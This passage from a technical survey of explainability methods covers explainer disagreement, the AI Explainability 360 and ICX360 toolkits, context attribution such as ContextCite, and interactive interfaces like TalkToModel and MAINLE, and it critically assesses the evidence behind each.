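| Zero for both | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Averages: debts 14,000, income 40,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 | −1 |

The same explanation gets the best possible score with one set of base values and the worst with the other. Having only two features exaggerates the effect, because the correlation must then be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. But the problem is real, because this applicant's income counts in their favour when compared with someone who has nothing and against them when compared with the average applicant.

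Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in images. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with the deletion metric, which removes pixels from most to least important and tracks how fast the model's output falls. The ranking of the methods depended on which values replaced the removed pixels. They also proved that for a linear model, one group of methods is optimal if the metric replaces pixels with zeros, and a different group is optimal if it adds random noise. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed information well and kept the images close to the model's training data.

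*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) includes the toolkit's monotonicity metric in a similar comparison and recommends testing with several base values. A lender, for example, could report scores using both an average applicant and a typical approved applicant as base values.

### When explainers disagree

A library with many explainers makes it easy to get several explanations of one prediction, and they often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used explanation methods (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods.

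The interviewees rarely compared the raw numbers, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. For two lists of the top $k$ features, feature agreement is the share of the $k$ features that appear on both lists, and rank agreement is the share that appear in the same position on both. If LIME's top three features are debts, income and age, and SHAP's are income, debts and years in work, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

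Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Agreement was lower for a network that classified news articles than for models that used tabular data. For the news network, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same image segments. The gradient-based methods, compared pixel by pixel, disagreed strongly, and one pair had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until their results settled, so a shortage of samples can't explain most of the disagreement.

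One of their measures, feature agreement, overstates agreement on the defendant data. These data have seven features and the comparison used the top five, so any two lists must share at least three. The measure therefore can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average about 0.71.

In a second study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of its disagreements and Gradient × Input, a gradient method, in only 7%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants resolve disagreements at work. Only 14 had met the problem there, and 12 of them (86%) described either personal rules of thumb or no method at all.

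#### What a disagreement reveals

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a disagreement between two explanations is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share basic choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which altered inputs count. Otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices, so one of the explanations is not necessarily a mistake.

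It goes too far, though. In the two-word example, closeness-weighted LIME and SHAP disagreed about word B because they weighted the same four texts differently. If each word had added a fixed amount to the score, the two methods would have agreed whatever the weights. Their disagreement therefore shows that the words interact in this model.

*XALIGN* (2026) applies this in a visual tool for comparing LIME with two versions of SHAP. It treats conflicts between explanations as a sign that an analyst should look more closely, because they may come from interactions, curved decision boundaries or sparse data. It also treats agreement as a sign of robustness, which is riskier because LIME and Kernel SHAP can both query the model on unrealistic inputs and then agree on an explanation that doesn't apply to real ones.

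Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations from pairs of models that made the same prediction. Across 20 data sets, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, although only 8.0% had none in common. In a case study of census data, sex was among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a set of boosted trees. A lender could pass or fail an audit of its explanations depending on which of two models it used, even for applicants who get the same prediction from both. Version 0.3.0 of IBM's toolkit includes Interpretable Model Differencing, which finds rules that describe where two classifiers give different results. It would not detect cases where the classifiers agree but their explanations differ.

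#### Choosing between the explanations

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them. This could help a bank building a new model, but not an auditor who must examine an existing one. The training also changes the model to suit the explainers, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence for either explanation.

Metrics for judging explanations also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria are sufficiency, which tests whether the chosen features alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether removing those features changes it.

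Suppose a model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or owes more than 10,000, and both are true of an applicant. The explanation "missed payment" is perfectly sufficient, because a missed payment alone leads to refusal. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the applicant's debt would still lead to refusal without the missed payment.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must justify their choice of criterion by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Sufficiency is the relevant test if the applicant above wants to know whether the stated reason was enough for a refusal, while comprehensiveness is the relevant one if they want to know whether fixing that problem would get them the loan. AI Explainability 360's personas could help with this choice, but its two metrics are the same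 regardless of who will read the explanation.

### The library and its rivals in 2026

The latest release of AI Explainability 360 on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages, is 0.3.0. The PyPI page, *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, lists 19 algorithms, almost twice as many as in 2021. The toolkit now covers time series as well as tables, text and images.

This variety makes the toolkit hard to install. CEM, ProfWeight and SHAP require Python 3.6, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2021, while ProtoDash, BRCG and LIME require Python 3.10. Algorithms that need different versions may not work in the same installation, so a bank that wants ProtoDash for the officer and CEM for Bob probably has to maintain two. It could avoid this by replacing CEM with the nearest-neighbour explainer, which also runs on Python 3.10. LIME and SHAP probably need separate installations too, even though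 they share a class.

Outside contributions have been slow to arrive. In 2021, Arya and colleagues expected version 0.2.2 to add four algorithms from other researchers by December. The project's version history skips from 0.2.1 to 0.3.0, and none of the four is among the 19 algorithms. In January 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *Trusted-AI/AIX360 issues and pull requests* listed recent fixes awaiting approval and a proposed method for counterfactual explanations that had been waiting four months.

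In their 2019 paper, Arya and colleagues compared the toolkit with eight others, and it was the only one with a tick in all six columns. But they chose the columns, and one of them, "persona-specific explanations", referred only to TED. The comparison is also out of date, since Alibi, a library from the company Seldon, was listed with only local post-hoc methods and now has global ones too.

| Library | Scope | Licence | Latest stable release |
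|---|---|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360 | Data, directly interpretable models, local and global post-hoc methods | Apache 2.0 | 0.3.0 |
| Alibi | Local and global post-hoc methods | Business Source License 1.1 | 0.9.6, April 2024 |
| InterpretML | Directly interpretable models and post-hoc methods | MIT | 0.7.8, March 2026 |

For a company, the licences matter as much as the methods. The Apache and MIT licences allow free commercial use. On 22 January 2024, Seldon (2024) moved all future releases of Alibi from Apache 2.0 to a more restrictive licence because it no longer thought the old terms reflected the software's value. Alibi remains free for uses outside production, according to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*. A lender that wants to use a current version to explain live decisions needs a different licence, but it can still use version 0.9.4, from 2023, under Apache 2.0. The *alibi* page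 on piwheels, which lists Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, showed no stable release after 0.9.6 as of September 2026.

InterpretML, which Microsoft started, is much more active. piwheels lists eight releases of *interpret-core* after version 0.7.0, between July 2025 and March 2026. For a lender that mainly wants an interpretable model, with LIME or SHAP as a supplement, InterpretML is probably the safest of the three.

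Three other general libraries have narrower or different aims. DALEX, for R and Python, concentrates on examining finished models, using local methods such as LIME and SHAP, and plots of a model's overall behaviour. Its GPL licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Captum is mainly for PyTorch developers. OmniXAI, from Salesforce, most closely resembles IBM's toolkit because it offers many kinds of explanation for tables, images, text and time series through one interface. Captum and OmniXAI have BSD licences, like FAT Forensics.

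## In-Context Explainability 360: the same design for language models

The explainers in AI Explainability 360 work on models that return a class or a number. A large language model returns text, so the software must convert that text to a number before it can fit a surrogate. The summarisation example in *ICX360* uses a news article about a human skull that workers found beside the M54 near Telford. The model's one-sentence summary mentions "a motorway in Shropshire" and "further skeletal remains". If deleting part of the article changes the wording of the summary, the explainer must measure how much the summary has changed.

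LIME would also be expensive for the many users who pay for every run. With its default settings, it would run the model 5,000 times to explain one summary of the article, which has only eight sentences and about 140 words. Users' documents are often far longer, and a score for each word of a long report would be tiring to read.

In November 2025, IBM Research presented In-Context Explainability 360 (ICX360), a Python toolkit that addresses these problems. It explains a response in terms of the prompt, including any documents in it, rather than the model's training data or internal mechanisms.

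### The parts and where they fit

| Part | What it does | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Segmenter | Splits the input into sentences, phrases or words | Representation |
| Infiller | Puts other text, or nothing, in place of a unit | Representation: the way back from a vector to a text |
| Model wrapper | Gives local and remote models the same interface | Sampling: running the black box |
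| Scalarizer | Turns each response into a number | Explanation generation: what the surrogate has to predict |
| Explainer | Chooses which units to alter and computes the explanation | Sampling and explanation generation |

The scalarizer is the new part. An ordinary classifier doesn't need one because its probability for a class is already a number.

The explainers in ICX360 follow the pattern of IBM's earlier library, AI Explainability 360, with one base class for black-box methods and another for methods that use the model's internals. A programmer can change the scalarizer with one setting, but replacing only the sampler means writing a new explainer, because each explainer combines a sampler with a way of computing the explanation. In this respect ICX360 is closer to AI Explainability 360 than to bLIMEy.

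ICX360 has two black-box explainers, MExGen and CELL. A third method, Token Highlighter, scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by the gradient of the response's likelihood, so it needs access to the model's internals.

### MExGen: sentences first, details later

MExGen scores parts of the input by their influence on the response. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024). For the article about the skull, it works as follows:

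1. The segmenter splits the article into sentences.
2. MExGen deletes sentences in different combinations, runs the model on each copy and applies the scalarizer.
3. It uses the results to score each sentence.
4. It splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases and leaves the others whole.
5. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with this mixture of sentences and phrases.

In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences of an article. For question answering, they split only the highest-scoring sentence, into words. Users can pick the sentences themselves or stop after the first round. As with DSEG-LIME's image segments, a sentence whose phrases have effects that cancel out gets a low score and is not split.

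MExGen deletes units by default. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having BERT write replacement words, which should make the copies read more naturally, but saw no measurable benefit.

#### Turning a response into a number

If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen can measure how likely the original response remains after a deletion:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\bigl(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x\bigr)$$

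Here $x$ is the altered article, $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original summary, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before token $t$. The software gives the model the original summary and records how probable each token is, so the model doesn't write a new one. If a deletion lowers $S$ from −0.5 to −1.5, a typical token has become about 2.7 times less likely.

This scalarizer may need probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because a deletion can make the original words very unlikely. A commercial service that reveals only the few most likely tokens may therefore not be enough. Many services return only text, and for these MExGen has the model write a new response and compares it with the original. The available comparisons include:

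- the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts
- BERTScore, which matches the tokens of one text with similar tokens in the other
- BARTScore, the probability that a second language model would produce the original response if given the new one
- entailment, meaning whether a second model judges that one text follows from the other.

The choice of scalarizer determines what counts as a change in the response. If deleting part of the input changes the response from "remains have been found" to "no remains have been found", a similarity score may barely change, while an entailment score should fall sharply. Text-only scalarizers also add noise if the model's output is partly random, since the response can then change without any deletion.

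Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probability where it is available, because explanations made with it did well even when the researchers measured the effect of deletions with BERTScore or BARTScore. Among the text-only options, BERTScore was the closest substitute. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 55% to 60% thought BERTScore explained a summary better, and about 35% chose log probability. The practitioners could judge only how convincing the explanations looked.

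#### Cheaper versions of LIME and SHAP

C-LIME, MExGen's version of LIME, uses ten copies per unit instead of a fixed number in the thousands, and removes at most three units at once. With 16 units, LIME's default for text would remove 8.5 on average, so a limited number of queries would go mostly to badly damaged articles. C-LIME gives the same total weight to the groups of copies missing one, two and three units, instead of using a distance kernel.

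L-SHAP approximates Shapley values using only nearby text. To score a unit, it measures the effect of removing it, alone or together with up to two of its four nearest neighbours (two on each side). It can't detect when the first sentence of an article matters only in combination with the last.

The simplest option, leave-one-out, removes each unit once and records the change. The table shows how many altered copies each method needs for the eight-sentence article if MExGen then splits two of the sentences into five phrases each, leaving 16 units.

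| Round | Units | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 8 | 8 | 50 | 80 |
| Sentences and phrases | 16 | 16 | 122 | 160 |
| Total | | 24 | 172 | 240 |

The L-SHAP figures assume the software reuses results that neighbouring units share. Scoring all 140 words with C-LIME in a single round would take 1,400 queries.

There are only 92 ways to remove one, two or three of eight sentences, so 80 queries can cover most of them and chance has little effect on the sentence scores. With 16 units there are 696 ways, and 160 queries cover less than a quarter of them.

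### Perturbation curves

A perturbation curve shows how much the output changes as the input loses more of its text, starting with the units that an explanation ranks highest. The horizontal axis gives the share of tokens removed, and the vertical axis gives the fall in a scalarizer. A steep initial rise means that the explanation has found text that the output depends on. Because the horizontal axis counts tokens, Monteiro Paes and colleagues rank units by score per token, so that long sentences have no advantage.

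The evaluation of MExGen used 100 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and 200 questions from SQuAD, where each answer comes from a Wikipedia paragraph. The table gives the area under the curve for the first 20% of tokens, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, gives all the tokens in a cluster the same score.

| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
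|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but by a wide margin only with DistilBart. L-SHAP did better than C-LIME in the third row, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that C-LIME consistently outperformed all the other methods. Leave-one-out came within 1.3 points of C-LIME in three of the five rows with about a tenth of the queries, so it is a sensible first try for someone who pays per query.

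The comparison with standard LIME is narrower, covering only DistilBart on XSUM, because Captum, the library used to run LIME, needed probabilities that the Flan-UL2 service didn't supply and didn't support Flan-T5-Large. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave LIME the same units as C-LIME and at least as many queries. C-LIME's curve was higher, but they plotted the result without reporting the area under the curve. *ICX360* cites it as evidence that C-LIME is more effective for the same number of queries. That is plausible, given how LIME uses its queries, but the evidence comes from 100 articles and one model with 306 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The test may also favor C-LIME, since removing the top 20% of an article resembles the small deletions on which C-LIME fits its scores.

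Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether MExGen's explanations help predict a model's answers. They asked a second language model to predict how the first would answer another question about the same SQuAD passage, with and without an explanation of its first answer. Naming the highest-scoring sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points for three models. Naming the highest-scoring word changed it by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. This supports MExGen's decision to start with sentences, at least for readers who want to predict the model, although the reader in this test was a language model.

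### CELL: a prompt that would have changed the answer

CELL looks for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a different kind of response. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, state the task as

$$\min_{x}\ f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\bigl(x_0,\, \mathrm{LLM}(x_0),\, \mathrm{LLM}(x)\bigr) \ge \delta$$

where $x_0$ is the original prompt, $x$ is the altered one and $f$ counts the replacements. The scoring function $g$ measures how different the new response is in the way that interests the user, and $\delta$ is the difference required. The user might look for a response that contradicts the original or one that is less helpful.

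In the toolkit's example, the prompt is "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" and the model answers "Airline". CELL replaces "way" with "price", and the model answers "$1,099". The scalarizer counts this as a contradiction, though a reader would probably call the new prompt a different question. The explanation does show that the answer depended on "way", but the same would be true of almost any competent model.

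The simpler of two search methods, m-CELL, replaces each word or group of words in turn. If no replacement changes the response enough, it keeps the best one and tries the remaining words. For a prompt of $n$ words, this can take $n(n+1)/2$ queries, or 91 for the travel question and 9,870 for the 140-word article. CELL's main method works within a fixed budget:

1. It creates a few altered prompts, some from the original and some from earlier alterations. A separate language model writes the replacement words.
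2. It makes further changes around each one, runs the model and scores the responses.
3. It keeps the most promising prompts, in smaller numbers each time, and makes more attempts around each.
4. It stops when a response passes the threshold or the budget runs out, and returns the best prompt found.

The travel question took ten of the 50 queries allowed. Luss and colleagues found that the number of queries levelled off as news articles got longer, while m-CELL became so slow that they stopped it after two minutes.

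They also tested both methods on 500 prompts about moral questions, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the black box. Replacing two words at a time, CELL found a contradictory response for 71% of prompts, compared with 59% for m-CELL. CELL's altered prompts differed from the originals by about a quarter of their words. With that many changes, it can be hard to tell which one caused the contradiction, and neither method guarantees the smallest possible edit.

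As a baseline, Luss and colleagues asked a language model to write the altered prompt directly. Its prompts produced contradictions in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. But the baseline had one attempt per prompt, whereas CELL could make repeated attempts. CELL's search also used the same kind of contradiction classifier that was later used to score the results.

### ContextCite: a few dozen queries for a long article

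The ICX360 paper compares the toolkit with six others in a table where only ICX360 has a tick in all five columns. Some of the missing ticks are questionable. The table marks Captum and ContextCite as unable to explain a full response, but the paper's text describes Captum as using the probability of the entire output, and ContextCite can score the sources for a whole response or any part of it.

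Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply LIME's idea to the documents in a prompt:

1. They split the documents into sentences and delete a random selection, with every combination equally likely.
2. They measure the probability $p$ of the original response and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
3. They fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso and use its coefficients as scores.

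Thirty-two queries were enough for a 98-sentence article about Antarctica, while C-LIME's first round would take 980. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but the Lasso can if nearly all the coefficients are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example it depended on two, and removing both had about the same effect as adding together the effects of removing each one separately.

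Besides the saving, ContextCite differs from C-LIME in the neighbourhood it samples. It removes half of the sentences on average, so its scores describe how the model behaves with much of the article missing, while C-LIME's scores describe how the model responds to small changes to the full text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores by using them to predict how random deletions would rank by their effect on the response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports a later test with Llama 3 8B, in which the rank correlation was 0.97 on TyDi QA, where a single article holds the answer, and 0.87 on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine documents. Trinh and colleagues point out that this measure favours ContextCite because it learns from the same kind of random deletions.

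Others have reduced the number of queries further. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each deletion based on earlier results and report up to 30% fewer queries at equal or better quality. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out score using a number of queries that depends on the required accuracy, not the prompt length. Their method needs gradients, so it can't be used on a model that returns only text, and its guarantee assumes that complex interactions contribute little.

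### When passages work together

Linear scores are misleading when passages overlap or depend on one another. Suppose a model gives the answer to a question a probability of 0.9 when it has the information it needs and 0.1 otherwise. In one case, passages A and B both state the answer. In the other, the question asks where a film's director was born, A names the director, and B gives the director's birthplace.

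| | Either passage is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with only one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out score for each passage | 0 | 0.8 |
| Linear coefficient for each, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Extra effect of having both | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The linear surrogate gives the same scores in both cases, and converting the probabilities as ContextCite does would not help. Leave-one-out distinguishes the cases but gives two passages scores of zero when each contains the answer. Such overlap is common when a search engine supplies the documents, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes. According to the same paper, exact Shapley values are feasible only for small numbers of documents, such as six.

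Two methods estimate the last row of the table directly. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the few combinations of units with a large joint effect. In a context of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that people marked as relevant. However, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions among up to five of 100 units.

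ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries. It relies on the observation that when a group of units has a strong joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, then extracts the interactions from them. Butler and colleagues found its surrogates about 15% to 25% more faithful than linear ones on average. As they added queries, ProxySPEX kept improving after a linear surrogate had stopped.

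Even so, the ProxySPEX experiments used between 1,792 and 7,168 queries for a HotpotQA context of 128 sentences, so they don't show that ProxySPEX would beat ContextCite with 32 queries. Matching the full surrogate's fidelity also took about 200 interaction terms, far too many to read. A user could start with ContextCite, then test the top two or three sentences for interactions by running every combination, which takes at most eight queries.

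Attribution is also harder when a model answers in several steps, because ContextCite scores a statement with the earlier part of the response held fixed. If the model has already written the director's name, deleting passage A may barely affect the final sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these intermediate sentences. In one of its examples, the graph found all three prompt sentences that an answer depended on, while direct attribution found one.

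### Influence is not the same as reasoning

A high score means that deleting the passage would change the response or make it less likely. The model may still have misread the passage. Suppose a passage reads "the bridge was due to open in 1932 but opened in 1934", and the model says that the bridge opened in 1932. The passage would probably get a high score, because the model took the wrong date from it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, which identifies what caused a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies what supports a statement, and might return nothing here.

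The distinction makes ContextCite useful for finding misreadings, but a user who sees a highlighted passage beside the answer may take it for a citation that confirms the date. Perturbation curves can't reveal this mistake, because deleting the passage changes the response even if the model misread it.

A passage can also support an answer but get a low score. The summary about the skull includes the word "Shropshire", which isn't in the article, so the model probably learned in training where Telford is. If the article had also given the county, deleting that detail might have changed nothing.

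Trinh and colleagues studied this effect by training three models on documents that contained some of the passages they later put in the prompts. They compared the rankings from four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after training. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had seen in training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

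Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. For someone who wants to know what influenced the response, a lower score may be correct, since the model can now answer without the passage. But a low score alone doesn't show whether a passage is irrelevant or contains information the model has already learned, so a program that discards low-scoring passages could remove evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

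Changing a fact is often more informative than deleting it. If the user edited the passage to say that the bridge was due to open in 1931, and the model then answered 1931, the user would know that the model was copying the planned date. This test takes one query, but someone has to work out which fact to change.

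## User interfaces and what people do with them

People can more easily work out which fact or figure to change when the software lets them test changes. Most people who receive an explanation never run the explainer themselves. They use an interface that someone else built, and its design affects what they can ask, how much they trust the answer and sometimes what they decide.

A static display presents one finished explanation, such as a bar chart of the reasons for refusing a loan. In an interactive interface, the user's actions change which explanation appears or what the software tests. For example, a loan officer might enter a lower debt figure for an applicant and get a new prediction. Enlarging the chart doesn't count as interaction in this sense, because the explanation stays the same. This distinction follows *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which also separates the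 interface from the system behind it, the software that computes, stores and delivers the explanations.

About half of the interfaces in published user studies are interactive. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles, of which 85 described their interface. Of these, 44 used interactive interfaces and 42 used static ones, with one article using both. Dashboards were the most common type, with 21, and only four interfaces were chatbots. The literature search ended in January 2024, so it missed most of the work that followed the spread of large language models.

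### The services behind an interactive explanation

X-SYS is a reference architecture, a general plan that developers adapt to their own systems. It divides the work among five components:

| Component | Job | When a loan officer lowers an applicant's debts |
|---|---|---|
| Interface services | Display explanations and turn clicks into requests | Send the new figure |
| Model services | Provide access to a known version of the model | Score the altered application |
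| Explanation services | Run the explainers | Compute a new explanation |
| Data services | Store inputs, reference data and earlier results | Retrieve the original application and save the new result |
| Orchestration and governance | Route requests, check permissions and keep logs | Confirm that the officer may see this applicant, and record the request |

Each action added to the interface depends on other components. Users can compare two versions of a model only if the system has kept both, and they can return to an earlier explanation only if the system has saved the session. A library such as AI Explainability 360 supplies explainers but few of the other components. Labarta and colleagues consider such toolkits sufficient for a single inspection, but not for repeated use by several kinds of people.

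Speed is a particular problem for local surrogates. Labarta and colleagues cite a guideline that software should respond within about one second to avoid interrupting the user's thoughts. A new prediction for the altered application takes one run of the model, but a new LIME explanation with the default settings for text takes 5,000. To meet the guideline, the model would have to complete each run in under 0.2 milliseconds or process many at once.

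Labarta and colleagues demonstrate the architecture with SemanticLens, a system for examining image models. Users can type a word such as "watermark" to find the parts of a network that respond to it, then strengthen or weaken one of them. If a component has activation $a$, the user's setting $m$, between −1 and 1, changes it to

$$a' = a\,(1 + m)$$

In one example, a medical model misclassified a picture of a melanoma because someone had added the word "regular" to the image. Setting $m = -1$ for a component that responded to such text switched that component off and changed the model's answer back to "melanoma".

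SemanticLens stays fast by describing the network's components in advance, which works because they are the same for every user. A lender, by contrast, can't prepare a surrogate for an altered application that nobody has submitted yet. SemanticLens also reads the network's internals, so it is weak evidence that the architecture would suit explainers that can only query a black box. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that one implementation doesn't establish the design's value to developers. They did not measure its speed under realistic load or test whether it helps users understand a model.

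### IXAII: four explainers in one interface

*IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) presents an interface that offers LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE, a method that generates several different counterfactuals for the same input. The interface has recommended views for developers, users, businesses, regulators and people affected by a decision. People can switch between explainers themselves, whereas IBEX translates their request into technical settings. They can also choose among text, rules, tables and charts, and consult a guide that matches questions to methods.

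Users of IXAII can draw false conclusions from combining explanations even when every explainer works correctly. Suppose LIME gives "debts over 10,000" a score of 0.3 and SHAP gives debts a score of 0.2. LIME's score compares that range of debts with all others, while SHAP's is the feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average one. A user who switches tabs may think the scores are conflicting estimates of the same quantity, or may average them. A recommended view can also mislead by leaving out an explanation, such as a counterfactual that would have shown that sex affected the decision.

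Speckmann and colleagues interviewed three experts and four lay users for one to two hours each. Most comments were positive. One lay user with no previous knowledge answered most of the exercise questions alone, but one expert thought lay users would need more context. Two experts wanted more ways for developers to explore the data. The interviews included no comparison interface, so they can't show whether four explainers are better than one.

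The prototype also used the Iris data set, which has only four measurements per flower. This kept attention on the interface, but it made the view for affected people hard to judge, because classifying a flower doesn't affect anyone.

### TalkToModel: from a typed question to a command

A chat interface spares users from finding the right tab. ConvXAI applies this idea to help with scientific writing, while TalkToModel works with any classifier for tabular data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a process that would handle a question about a loan as follows:

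1. The user types "What if this applicant's debts were 5,000 lower?"
2. A language model translates the question into commands: select this applicant, reduce debts by 5,000, predict.
3. The software runs the commands on the lender's model.
4. It inserts the results into a prewritten sentence.
5. If the user then asks "And if they were 10,000 lower?", another command retrieves the selection from the previous question.

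The language model can write only valid commands, because the software blocks any word that the command language doesn't allow at that point. But a valid command may still not match what the user asked. If the language model sets the debts to 5,000 instead of reducing them by 5,000, the lender's model will return a correct prediction for an applicant with the wrong amount of debt.

Slack and colleagues tested the translation on questions that crowd workers had reworded. Their best language model produced exactly the expected commands for 63.5% of questions about credit, 66.4% about criminal defendants and 76.8% about diabetes. When a question required a combination of commands absent from the training examples, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. Current language models would probably do much better but could still make this kind of mistake.

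The prewritten sentences help users notice when an answer covers the wrong data. When someone asks about patients over 30, the answer begins by stating that it covers data with age greater than 30, so a user who meant "under 30" can see the problem immediately. However, the templates also add judgements, such as labelling body mass index "highly important" in one example where its average rank was 2.86 among eight features.

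#### How TalkToModel picks an explainer

For feature attributions, TalkToModel tries LIME with four kernel widths and Kernel SHAP, then keeps the most faithful result. It adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes:

$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\epsilon_n$ is a list of random numbers, one per feature. The vector $m$ has a one for each feature that receives noise and a zero for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. The software calculates this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half of the features, and sums the results.

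This test orders features by the absolute size of their scores, so an explanation with every sign reversed does exactly as well as the correct one. The test could therefore select an explanation that presents an applicant's debts as evidence for approval.

The selection also takes up to 200,000 runs of the model for one patient, in addition to those needed to compute the explanations. The diabetes data have eight features, so the software tests four sets of top features for each of the five candidates, with 10,000 noisy copies per set. Candidates with the same top features can share results.

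### MAINLE: putting a decision tree into words

MAINLE uses language models for more of the process. Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, in *MAINLE* (2025), divide the work among four agents:

- The **parser** asks the user for the input and its predicted class until it has every value.
- The **explainer** runs LORE, which fits a decision tree near the input and extracts rules and counterfactuals.
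- The **translator** writes out the tree's reasoning in full sentences.
- The **simplifier** shortens the text, replaces numbers with words such as "high", and answers further questions.

LORE's surrogate tree may already misdescribe the black box, and each later step can add another error. An explanation such as "Your debts are high" gives an applicant no threshold to check. The simplifier also receives no information about the original model, and when a user asked about the model in one published conversation, it treated the surrogate tree as the model.

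The follow-up answers are the riskiest, because the simplifier writes them without running the black box. In another conversation, MAINLE gives a flower's relatively high sepal width as one reason a classifier labelled it *virginica*. The user asks what the class would be if the sepal width were low, and the simplifier answers that this would shift the flower towards one of the other two species.

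A rule that explains a prediction doesn't establish that changing one of its conditions would change the result, because another path through the tree may lead to the same result. Similarly, paying off debts doesn't help an applicant whom the lender's model would also refuse for a missed payment. LORE's counterfactual rules could show whether the change alters the tree's prediction, and querying the classifier once with the changed input would show whether it alters the classifier's.

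Serafim and colleagues asked 25 people to each rate, from 1 to 5, one pair of explanations: the translator's text and the simplified version.

| Criterion | Full text | Simplified text |
|---|---|---|
| Free of technical jargon | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Simple | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Concise | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Complete | 3.4 | 3.1 |

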